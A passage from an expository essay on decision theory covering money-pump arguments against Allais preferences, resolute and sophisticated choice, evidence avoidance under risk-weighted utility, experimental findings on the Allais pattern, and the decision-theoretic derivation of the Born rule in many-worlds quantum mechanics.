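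| Plan | Value before the news | Value after "it's 1–34" |
|---|---|---|
| L2: take the £2,400 | 2,400.0 | 2,400.0 |
| L1: take Q | 2,392.5 | 2,404.8 |
| L4: take the £2,400 | 590.4 | 2,400.0 |
| L3: take Q | 591.6 | 2,404.8 |

When the choice is between L1 and L2, Clara plans to take the safe £2,400 but changes her mind after the news. The news roughly triples both her chance of losing with Q and her chance of winning the extra £100. The weight she gives to losing also triples, from 1.3% to 3.8%. But the weight she gives to the extra £100 quadruples, from 24% to 96%, because she had discounted it heavily while it was unlikely.

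Other people with Allais's preferences depart from a plan to take Q. Someone who uses the weighted-linear formula and gives double weight to getting nothing makes this plan because she ranks L3 just above L4. After the news, she values Q at only £2,357, so she takes the £2,400.

Clara foresees that she will change her mind and end up with L1 if she hears the news, so she would pay up to about £7.49 for the organiser to keep quiet until she has chosen, or to commit her to the £2,400. If she pays £5, she has £2,395 whichever ticket comes up. But she could have heard the news for free, taken the £2,400 and been £5 better off on every ticket.

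### From one tree to a general argument

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of example into an argument for expected utility theory. As *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* explains, he relied on two requirements. At each point in a tree, an agent should choose the prospect she likes best among those still open, given what she expects to do later. Her choices should also match the plan she would pick if she had to settle everything at the start. Under some technical assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility can always meet both requirements. When Clara takes Q, she follows her current preference but abandons her plan.

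A **money pump** is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends arguments based on money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments*. His agents know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. Clara's £5 payment is an example of his basic money pump against violations of independence.

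Gustafsson gives another money pump against Allais's preferences, and in this one Clara learns nothing about the ticket before choosing. The organiser tosses a coin and gives her L4 on heads and L1 on tails. Before drawing the ticket, he offers to swap L4 for L3, or L1 for L2, for a fee of £1. She will accept either swap, because L3 is worth £1.19 more to her than L4, and L2 is worth £7.49 more than L1.

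| | £0 | £2,400 | £2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 on heads, L1 on tails | 33.5% | 50% | 16.5% |
| L3 on heads, L2 on tails | 33.5% | 50% | 16.5% |

The swaps leave her with the same chances of the same prizes, but £1 poorer. So before the toss she would pay the organiser 50p not to offer the swaps, even though she could refuse them for free.

The argument that Clara's preferences are irrational needs these premises:

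- If she strictly prefers one thing to another, she would pay some small amount to get it.
- The same chances with less money are worse. (Only the coin version needs this.)
- She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without already having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay for something that she knows she could keep for free.
- If her preferences would make her do this in some possible situation, even though she is otherwise rational, the preferences are irrational.
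- What she should choose at a point in the tree doesn't depend on branches she can't reach from there.

Most of the dispute is about the last premise, called **decision-tree separability**. Someone who thinks the outcome on tails can affect the value of the outcome on heads will probably also think that one branch of a decision tree can affect the value of another. The premise is harder for Clara to reject, because she defended L2 by saying that she has to choose while every prize is still possible. Once she hears "it's 1–34", most of the tickets are ruled out, and her defence doesn't explain why those tickets should still matter.

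Gustafsson stresses in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that arguments for different versions of independence need different assumptions. The £5 example works against someone whose strict preference reverses, but not against someone who prefers Q to £2,400 and is indifferent between L1 and L2. To rule out the second person's preferences, *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes that she can rank any two prospects and that her ranking is transitive. It defends each assumption with a further money pump.

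### Choosing afresh, looking ahead or keeping to the plan

Whether Clara loses money depends on how she makes choices in a decision tree. If she chooses afresh at each point, she sees no reason to pay £5, because she intends to take the £2,400 anyway. Then she hears the news and takes Q. She pays nothing but ends up with L1, which she ranked below L2.

With **sophisticated choice**, she predicts what she will do at the end of the tree and works backwards from there. She reasoned this way when she paid £5.

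Under **resolute choice**, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defends, she adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out. She listens to the news, takes the £2,400 even though she by then prefers Q, and pays nothing.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld thinks Clara does nothing wrong by paying. She knew she would take Q after the news, so a free £2,400 was never available to her. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that it was unavailable only because she insists on following her later preference, and someone who rejects sophisticated choice will want a reason for insisting on this. Gustafsson answers that paying may well be rational given Clara's preferences, but the argument is about whether the preferences themselves are rational. I think this answer is better because it doesn't require any of her choices to be a mistake.

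Resolute choice avoids the loss, but it is hard to say why Clara would take the £2,400 when she prefers Q. *Money-Pump Arguments* goes through several explanations and rejects them all:

- She acts against her preference. But her preference should already reflect everything she cares about, so it is irrational to act against it.
- She changes her preferences when she adopts the plan. But if she has to give up her original preferences to avoid losing money, that suggests they were irrational.
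- Adopting the plan makes her unable to take Q. But then adopting it is an extra option that wasn't in the original tree, and the organiser could charge her for it.
- She cares about keeping to her plans. But having made a plan isn't a reason to follow it once the reasons for making it no longer apply.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* defends the idea that Clara may act against her preference. The Cookie Monster wants only cookies and likes them all equally. His desire for cookies doesn't seem to settle whether he should give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100, so either choice looks rational. If Clara's only goal is money, Q and the £2,400 are likewise both reasonable ways to pursue it. So she can take the £2,400 after the news, avoid the loss and keep Allais's preferences.

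Alternatively, Clara may care about prospects for their own sake. She should then follow her ranking of them, and we can't call her irrational for paying £5, because it gets her the prospect she wants. But this defence has a serious drawback. If someone loved certainty enough to prefer a sure £10 to a gamble that pays at least £20 in every state, we couldn't call her irrational either.

This is a good answer to the claim that instrumental rationality requires everyone to have separable preferences. But if Clara may act against her ranking of prospects whenever both options are reasonable, it is no longer clear how the ranking is supposed to guide her.

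### The mother's second toss

Machina uses the mother with one treat to raise the same problem. Suppose she tosses a coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright. If she considers only the options still open to her, he is right. But if he wins the next toss, Abigail can make the same argument, and neither will ever get the treat.

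The mother replies that Benjamin has had his chance. Machina thinks anyone with non-separable preferences can reply like this. On his view, a risk that someone has run still matters to her after it fails to materialise. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes him as saying that the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. She should therefore judge her options at each point in the tree as parts of the prospect she started with.

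The quadratic formula from the hospital example illustrates this. If the mother ignores the first toss, a second toss scores 12 and giving Abigail the treat scores 10. But a policy of tossing again whenever Benjamin loses the first toss gives Abigail a ¼ chance overall, which scores 10 + 8 × ¼ × ¾ = 11.5. Always stopping after one toss scores 12, so the mother should stop.

Clara can reason the same way. After the news, she compares L2 with L1 instead of £2,400 with Q, so she still takes the £2,400. In the other tree, she compares L3 with L4 and takes Q. She carries out both plans and never pays to bind herself. She makes the same choices as a resolute agent, but she no longer acts against her preference.

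The mother's use of this reply is principled because she cares about giving each child a fair chance, and after the toss it is still true that Benjamin had one. She could have told both children beforehand that there would be only one toss, and anyone who thinks lotteries can be fair would have understood why. The reply also doesn't require an unusual theory of choice, because she can describe the outcomes as "Abigail, after a fair toss" and "Abigail, with no toss".

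The reply looks more like a convenience for Clara. Suppose she hears that her ticket is in 1–34, but has forgotten whether tickets 35–100 would have paid £2,400 or nothing. If forgone risks count, she has to find out before choosing, even though the answer doesn't affect what she can win. Someone who would feel lucky or unlucky depending on the answer has a reason to ask, but Clara only wanted a guarantee before the draw, so the reply mainly protects her from the money pump.

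It is also unclear how far back she should go. If the risk from tickets 35–100 still counts, the risk from an operation she had last year might count too. The mother doesn't have this difficulty, because the only risks that matter to her are the ones connected with the treat. (Machina's reply would mean something different in a branching universe, where the other branch still exists.)

### Paying not to know

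Clara's willingness to pay for silence conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain that the theorem compares choosing now with choosing after you gather free evidence and update your beliefs. If you maximise expected utility, gathering the evidence first is never worse, and it is strictly better if the evidence might change your choice.

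In the bag example, Ruth preferred prospect B, which had an expected utility of 8.0. If she can learn the colour of the ball before choosing, she will take A on red, B on white and either one on blue. Her expected utility rises to 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.8. If she can learn only whether the ball is blue, she will take B either way, and her expected utility stays at 8.0.

In general, getting news before you choose can't lower your expected utility. After any piece of news, the option you choose is at least as good, given that news, as the one you would have chosen without it. Your expected utility before the news is the average of the values of the options you would choose after each piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news.

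The averaging step fails for Clara. After hearing "it's 1–34" she has an option worth £2,404.80 to her, and after hearing "it's 35–100" she has one worth £2,400. Both are at least as good as the £2,400 she would have had without the news. Yet beforehand, she values hearing the news at only £2,392.50. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit Wakker with proving in 1988 that under every theory that permits violations of the sure-thing principle, hearing news has negative value in some choice. The result assumes sophisticated choice. A resolute agent can listen to the news and ignore it, so the news never harms her.

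Good's theorem may have exceptions even for people who maximise expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and questions the proof's presuppositions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. So avoiding free information isn't always irrational. But the organiser's news is free and accurate, and Clara responds to it as her own theory recommends, so her case is harder to excuse.

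Buchak defends people like Clara by pointing out that accurate evidence can still lead to a worse result. If ticket 1 comes up, the news costs Clara £2,400, because she takes Q and gets nothing. If any of tickets 2–34 comes up, she gains £100 from the news. The possible benefits of evidence always outweigh this risk for someone who maximises expected utility, but may not for someone who prefers safety.

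This defence is consistent, because avoiding the news is a way of choosing L2 over L1. If that preference is rational, it would be strange to object to Clara acting on it. But it also means that she pays to prevent herself from making a choice she would consider correct at the time, and not because she expects to misunderstand the news.

Buchak also suggested that avoiding evidence might be reasonable for someone pursuing practical goals but wrong for someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this distinction doesn't help. Suppose someone is 65% confident that it will rain, and a free weather report would make her either 70% or 60% confident, with equal probability. We can score her accuracy by how far her confidence is from the truth, so 0 is perfect.

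| | Rain, 70% (probability 0.35) | Rain, 60% (0.30) | No rain, 60% (0.20) | No rain, 70% (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | −0.129 | −0.267 | −0.600 | −0.700 |
| Doesn't read it | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.650 | −0.650 |

With r(p) = p², reading the report has a value of −0.470 under Buchak's formula, and not reading it has a value of −0.455. So if she is cautious about accuracy in the way Buchak allows people to be cautious about money, she should not read the report. The worst result in the table is being 70% confident of rain on a dry day, and she can avoid it only by not reading the report.

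A common scoring rule uses the squared distance between a person's confidence and the truth. By that rule, someone who takes the ordinary average should read the report, because reading it lowers her expected error from 0.2275 to 0.2250. But many cautious people would expect to score better by that rule if they adopted a confidence other than their own. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use a different rule for r(p) = p². It divides the squared distance by the larger of the person's confidence in rain and her confidence in no rain.

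The accuracy of a belief now depends on the believer's attitude to risk. This fits badly with Buchak's theory, which is attractive partly because it separates attitudes to risk from values. Campbell-Moore and Salow don't say whether we should reject Buchak's kind of caution or accept that avoiding evidence can be good for an inquirer, but they show that Buchak can't easily limit the problem to practical decisions. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* extends the problem to groups. It questions the assumption, behind much diversity training, that people will take in accurate information about inequality when they receive it.

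### Many small gambles

Resolute choice protects Clara from money pumps, but it may also eliminate her caution. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, starts from a story Samuelson told about a colleague. Samuelson offered him an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which would win him $5,000 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of losing money overall.

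Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't accept a series of bets if he would refuse a single one at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Buchak's theory allows this combination of preferences. For example, a bet might have an equal chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. With the risk function r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, one bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25. Two bets lose $200 with probability ¼, gain $100 with probability ½ and gain $400 with probability ¼, so together they are worth −200 + (¾)² × 300 + (¼)² × 300 = −$12.50.

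| Number of bets | Average gain | Value to the colleague | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,004.56 | $40.05 |

The value per bet approaches the average gain of $50 as the number of bets increases. Wins and losses partly cancel, so a bad overall result becomes less likely and a cautious person has less to worry about.

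People are rarely offered a hundred bets at once, but they make many small risky choices over their lives. Thoma mentions choosing between a bicycle and an unreliable train, or between a dull restaurant and an unpredictable one. If the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet, someone with r(p) = p² who plans two journeys together will cycle both times, but if she plans three together, she will take the train every time.

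Thoma then adds a common view about rational planning, on which a simplified decision is rational only if the agent has good reason to think she would make the same choice after considering everything relevant. For a resolute agent, this includes the other risks she will take in her life. She should therefore treat a small gamble as one of many, and so choose almost as if she maximised expected utility.

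The same reasoning undermines Clara's Allais preferences. If she faced the choice between L1 and L2 a hundred times, with a separate draw each time, she would value always taking L1 at a few hundred pounds more than the certain £240,000 from always taking L2. If she were resolute and expected this series, she would choose L1 each time. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a related problem in *Risk writ large*, where they take the risk function from Buchak's book and describe Allais's gambles as part of a person's whole life. One natural way of doing this makes the agent risk-seeking.

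One reply is to give up resolute choice, but a sophisticated agent who knows he will be offered exactly a hundred of Samuelson's bets, one at a time, will refuse them all. He knows he will refuse the last bet, so he treats the one before it as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. He would also pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accepting them all, although he could accept them without paying. If he doesn't know when the series will end, he can't reason backwards in this way and may accept the bets.

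Another reply is to let people choose how many decisions to consider together, or whether to keep to their plans. Thoma objects that we could then predict little about what anyone will do from their risk function. A very cautious person may accept Samuelson's bet because she thinks about her whole life, while a bolder person may refuse it because she thinks only about today. Buchak wanted the function to describe a stable way of pursuing goals, so the objection counts against this reply. It also bears on the Cookie Monster defence, which allowed Clara to act against her ranking of prospects.

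Rachael Briggs makes a related objection, that Buchak's agents lose a useful way of simplifying decisions because the value of a gamble depends on what else they face. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* maintains that these agents are still rational. They may be, but they need to know much more about the rest of their lives to make even small decisions.

Thoma's argument works best for small, independent risks that come up often. It has less force against caution about a single large risk, such as losing a home, because a lifetime of small gains may not make up for the loss. It also doesn't give the hospital a reason to stop tossing coins, because each patient denied a kidney without a toss has had no chance of getting one, even if good and bad luck roughly even out for the hospital over a thousand kidneys.

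## Experiments on what people choose

Clara is an invented character with Allais's preferences. Experiments can measure how many real people choose as she does, although the result depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenter offers. Researchers have also asked whether people who break the axioms would want to correct themselves.

### How common the Allais pattern is

L1 to L4 come from an experiment with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Of the 72 people asked, 82% preferred L2 to L1 and 83% preferred L3 to L4. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61% made both choices, but these figures can't all be exact, because the first two imply that at least 65% made both. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, found the same inconsistency when they reconstructed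 the answers, and suspected a rounding or reporting error.

Their paper reanalyses 81 experiments from 29 studies. The figures below come from the accepted manuscript, which has slightly more data (9,152 pairs of answers from 83 experiments). Overall, most people's answers fit expected utility theory. With imaginary prizes, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse, choosing L1 and L4. With real prizes, the reverse was slightly more common.

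Experiments by Conlisk (1989), Fan (2002) and Baillon and colleagues (2016), all of them in the reanalysis, give an idea of the range.

| Experiment | People | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk: millions of imaginary dollars | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk: similar prizes, lotteries shown in stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk: small real prizes | 49 | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
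| Fan: small real prizes, middle prize close to the top one | 202 | 62.4% | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Fan: small real prizes, middle prize far below the top one | 202 | 88.6% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues: small real prizes, probability split almost evenly | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate the effect of each design feature while holding the others fixed. Showing a lottery as a plain list of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, makes the Allais pattern about 13.5 percentage points more likely. Their estimates imply that a tenfold increase in the top prize adds about 11 points when prizes are real and 4 when they are imaginary. Using imaginary prizes adds about 10 points by itself, but this estimate isn't statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same article. The effects of prize size and of using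 real prizes are also hard to separate, because few experimenters can afford to pay out large prizes.

The last row of the table needs more explanation. In Allais's own questions, taking the gamble instead of the sure sum moves 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. The second question then offers a 10% chance of the top prize or an 11% chance of the middle one, and these chances are so similar that people may just choose the larger prize. The reverse pattern tends to appear when the experimenter splits the probability evenly. For example, the first question might offer a sure middle prize or a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing. The second would then offer a 50% chance of the middle prize or a 25% chance of the top one. Someone with the reverse pattern chooses the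 gamble in the first question and the 50% chance of the middle prize in the second.

Buchak's formula can't produce this pattern for a cautious person. Let the middle prize have utility m. The gamble offers the same extra value from the top prize in both choices, so only the loss from giving up some chance of the middle prize can differ. For Clara, with r(p) = p^1.3, this loss is (1 − r(0.75)) × m = 0.31m in the first choice and (r(0.5) − r(0.25)) × m = 0.24m in the second. So if she takes the gamble in the first choice, she must also take the riskier option in the second. Any convex r gives the same result, whatever the prizes and however the experimenter splits the probability. Buchak's theory is about which preferences are rational, so the pattern doesn't refute it, but it does show that a convex r can't describe how people in general choose.

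Researchers also disagree about what causes the ordinary Allais pattern. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) argue that people are averse to receiving nothing, and found weak or no evidence in their laboratory experiments that certainty matters. A low utility for £0 can't explain the pattern, so people would have to be averse to accepting any chance of nothing when another option avoids it.

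Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais pattern fragile, which is a fair objection to the claim that people generally choose this way. But they point out that larger prizes make the pattern more likely, so it may be most common in the rare decisions where people have a lot at stake. Allais's argument about what a rational person may choose doesn't depend on how many people agree with him.

### Preference or noise

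Kahneman and Tversky gave their other version of Allais's questions to 95 people. Of these, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the **common-ratio effect**, because dividing both probabilities in the first choice by the same number gives the second choice.

Careless answers can make the majority switch between the two choices even if nobody's preferences reverse. Suppose 100 people all maximise expected utility. Eighty slightly prefer the certain 3,000, and 20 strongly prefer the gamble. In the first choice, everyone picks what they prefer. In the second, every difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large, so the 80 people with a slight preference may be close to guessing. If they split evenly and the other 20 still choose the gamble, 60 of the 100 people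 choose the chance of 4,000.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 online participants for valuations instead of choices. In a valuation task, a person might state how large a guaranteed prize would have to be to be as good as a gamble, and then do the same with all the chances reduced by the same proportion. Expected utility theory requires the two answers to be equal. If people are as likely to answer too high as too low, their errors cancel out on average. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

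This is a large study, and it weakens the usual inference from the common-ratio effect. But it relies on assumptions about how people make errors when they state values, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests can be biased too. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* compares pairwise choices with rankings. Its data suggest that much of the common-ratio effect comes from asking people to choose between two options at a time. However, people still violated expected utility in other ways when they ranked the options.

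A null result on average could also arise if people depart from expected utility in different directions for different lotteries. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues test combinations of the common-ratio questions and Allais's original kind across a wide range of probabilities and prizes. They find regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility don't predict, and propose a new model based on what they call "upside potential". If they are right, the leading alternatives go wrong by predicting that people depart from expected utility in the same way for every lottery.

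### Testing whether rank matters

Most experiments on Allais's lotteries don't test rank dependence directly, since several theories predict the same choices. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger designed a more direct test in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020). Cumulative prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's later theory, which weights gains by rank as Buchak's formula does. Bernheim and Sprenger gave people lotteries with three prizes, raised one prize slightly, and measured how large a cut in another prize people would accept in return. They then checked whether the size of that cut changed when the third prize moved to a different rank.

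Suppose Clara has a 40% chance of prize X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Z is always the smallest. A rank-dependent theory gives Y a weight of r(0.7) − r(0.4) = 0.325 if X is larger than Y, and r(0.3) = 0.209 if Y is larger than X. The weight of Z is 1 − r(0.7) = 0.371 in both cases.

| Order of the prizes | Weight of Y | Weight of Z | Cut in Z that offsets an extra £1 in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
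| X, Y, Z | 0.325 | 0.371 | 88p |
| Y, X, Z | 0.209 | 0.371 | 56p |

An expected-utility maximiser whose utility equals pounds would accept a cut of £1 in both cases. Bernheim and Sprenger found that the rank of the third prize made almost no difference, although standard versions of cumulative prospect theory predict a large effect. They also rejected the explanation that rank mattered so little because people weight probabilities almost linearly. Their results are evidence against rank dependence in most people's choices, and suggest that an aversion to complicated lotteries may explain some of the behaviour economists had attributed to it.

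### Tossing a coin out of fairness or indecision

Allais's questions involve only one person's money, so we learn little from them about Diamond's hospital. An experimenter can offer people a coin toss between two recipients, but someone might accept it because they can't decide. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017) shows why this possibility matters. They asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times, and in some cases told them that the same question would come three times in a row. A large majority gave different answers to at least some of the repeated questions, even when the repetitions came in a row.

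Forgetting is unlikely to explain why participants changed their answers, since they had just seen the same question. Many seem to have randomised on purpose, by spreading their answers over both options. They can't have been trying to be fair, because nobody else received anything. The experiment also included an Allais question with small real prizes, and Blavatskyy and colleagues record that 85% of its 80 participants answered consistently with expected utility. So people can like randomising without having Allais's preferences.

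Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong's *Probabilistic social preference* (2018) takes up Machina's example of the mother and studies choices between allocations to different people. A fair chance can matter in these choices because somebody may lose out. But an indecisive person may toss a coin whether or not the choice affects others, so a preference for randomising here still needs to be compared with private choices like those in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment.

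Further questions would help to show whether the mother tosses a coin out of fairness or indecision. If she cares about fairness, she should still want a toss when she finds the choice easy, and she should prefer a fair coin to one that favours Abigail nine times in ten. Fairness gives her no reason to toss a coin between two treats for herself. If she is indecisive, she may well toss a coin in that case too, and a biased coin will do as well as a fair one. She should lose interest in the toss once she has a clear favourite. Someone who cares about fairness might also give up the toss if Abigail needed the treat much more, so the test works best when the children have equal claims and the mother likes one of them slightly more.

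### What people think after seeing the axioms

Savage changed his answers to Allais's questions after thinking about them, but Allais did not change his. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether 29 people would change theirs. Participants answered Allais's questions, read an argument against their own position, and answered again. The Allais pattern remained the most common. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments confirmed the result.

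Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to a different conclusion with 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates. They first explained six axioms as rules, using coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it make a choice for them, possibly for real money, or to choose for themselves. Between 82% and 90% accepted each rule, and 83% accepted the independence axiom. The experiment also included reversed rules, such as one that picks C over A for people who prefer A to B and B to C. Subjects accepted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

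Subjects then chose between actual lotteries, and 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither.

| Response to a conflict | All six axioms | Independence only |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 16% |

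In another 37% of all conflicts, subjects kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the choices that people corrected as mistakes, much as Savage regarded his own. This is reasonable for those people, but for independence, which matters most here, subjects corrected their choices in only about a third of conflicts.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also confronted people with their own choices that broke the axioms, after splitting each axiom into steps small enough to seem obvious. Herweg and colleagues report that people in such studies, on average, revised their choices towards independence, but they worry that these methods make the axioms look better than they are. A rule about coloured circles doesn't show why someone might want an exception, and any sensible rule looks attractive next to its opposite.

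Their own experiment, with 237 subjects, left out the reversed rules and showed what both lotteries would pay for each number the computer might draw. It included branch independence, the rule that Tom broke when a change in the shared blue prize reversed his ranking. Only 40% of subjects accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

Subjects could then revise all their answers, including those that didn't conflict. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and choosing consistently with it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. With four axioms per person, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them, people never broke the axiom. A quarter were clear violations, and the remaining cases were ambiguous. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional.

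The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that were likely to provoke regret, so they may have found more intentional violations than they would have with other lotteries. And a person who rejects a rule may only want to make her own choices, without thinking the rule is wrong.

One of their axioms makes it hard to treat persistence as proof of rationality. They offered subjects these two lotteries, with prizes in euros:

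| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. Choosing the second violates stochastic dominance, which even Allais considered a requirement of rationality. Someone may still choose it to avoid seeing the option she turned down pay €30. In the experiment, clear violations of dominance were intentional about as often as they were mistakes. If keeping a preference after reflection were enough to make it rational, dominance would not be a requirement of rationality either.

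Data like these can refute Savage's claim that nobody would deliberately break his axioms. They can also show that some people regard their own violations as errors, which is a good reason for those people to change. But they can't show whether the people who persist are right. Choices alone are even less informative because they don't reveal how a person describes the outcomes, so they can't establish whether the hospital's coin toss breaks the independence axiom.

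### What one comparison at a time can miss

Experimenters can detect non-separable preferences with Allais's questions because each option specifies what all 100 tickets pay. Many surveys use narrower questions. People who design automated rules for allocating kidneys or food donations often describe a single case, ask which of two decisions is better, and combine the answers into a rule. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines how this method works when the people surveyed care about the rule as a whole.

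Suppose a hospital has two kidneys to allocate, and for each one it must choose between a patient from the north of the city and one from the south. An administrator wants the two districts to get equal shares, so she scores each allocation by subtracting the squared difference between the north's share and one half. She also adds 0.1 to the score for each kidney that goes north, because the northern patients would live slightly longer.

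| Rule | Equal shares | Longer lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys go north | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| One goes to each district | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Both kidneys go south | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

We could also ask her about one case without saying what happens in the other. If the other kidney goes north, giving this one to the south is better by 0.15. If the other goes south, giving this one to the north is better by 0.35. If she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, giving this one to the north is better by 0.10 on average. She gives the same answer about the other case, so a program that adds up her answers sends both kidneys north, which scores 0.15 less than her favourite rule.

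Her concern for equal shares has no effect on her answers, because it raises the north's advantage by 0.25 in one possibility and lowers it by 0.25 in the other. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly non-separable concerns cancel out completely in this way. More answers of the same kind can't reveal them, even if the researcher suspects they exist. Weaker concerns may leave some trace, but a researcher using a method that assumes separability will misinterpret it.

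Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what they want from the whole rule, and using those answers to interpret their judgments about cases. They also recommend letting people say they are torn between two options, or that neither matters to them. In their simulations, a program needed considerably fewer questions to learn someone's preferences when it allowed such answers. These results come from a formal model, so we can't infer from them how many people have concerns of this kind.

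The same difficulty arises with Machina's mother. If someone asks her which child should get the treat when the coin lands heads, she will say that she doesn't mind, and she will say the same about tails. To find out that she wants a different child to get it in each case, they would have to ask her about heads and tails together.

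## Branching universes and copied agents, where every outcome is real

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of states such as "spin up" and "spin down". Each state has a number called its amplitude. According to the textbooks, a measurement produces just one of the results, and the probability of each result is its squared amplitude, which is known as the **Born rule**. The many-worlds interpretation leaves out the step in which one result is selected. The superposition spreads from the particle to the measuring device and then to the person reading it, so one of her successors sees "up" and another sees "down". Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two branches from noticeably affecting each other, which physicists call decoherence. Each branch keeps its squared amplitude as a weight, but it is no longer obvious what the weight is a probability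 of.

Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, splits the problem of probability in many-worlds quantum mechanics into two questions. The first is whether an outcome can have a probability at all if every outcome is certain to occur. The second is why, if it can, that probability should equal the squared amplitude (the Born rule). People who believe in many worlds need answers to decide how to act. They also need them because much of the evidence for quantum mechanics is the Born rule's success in experiments.

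### How branch weights become an average

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer from decision theory. If a rational person has to treat branch weights exactly as other people treat probabilities, then the weights do everything we need probabilities to do. The philosopher David Wallace developed this into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. He considers someone who believes in many worlds, knows the quantum state of her branch, and ranks the measurements and payments she could arrange. These are his main assumptions about her preferences:

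| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves her branch. |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind whether a branch splits, as long as the rewards stay the same. |
| Consistency over time | If none of her successors prefers the second of two continuations, and some prefer the first, then she prefers the first too. |
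| Continuity | A small enough change to two acts doesn't reverse her preference between them. |

Suppose an agent can bet on a measurement whose outcomes, "up" and "down", have equal weights. One bet pays a prize on "up" and the other pays the same prize on "down". After either bet, her successors can erase the record of the measurement and keep only the prize, if they have one. They don't mind doing this, so by consistency over time she doesn't mind it either. Once the record is erased, both bets leave the same physical state, with two branches of weight ½, one with the prize and the other without. The two bets are therefore equally good.

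No such argument works for an ordinary coin. The axioms of decision theory are consistent with giving heads a probability of 99 in 100, and because only one side comes up, something must break the symmetry between them, which isn't necessary when both results occur.

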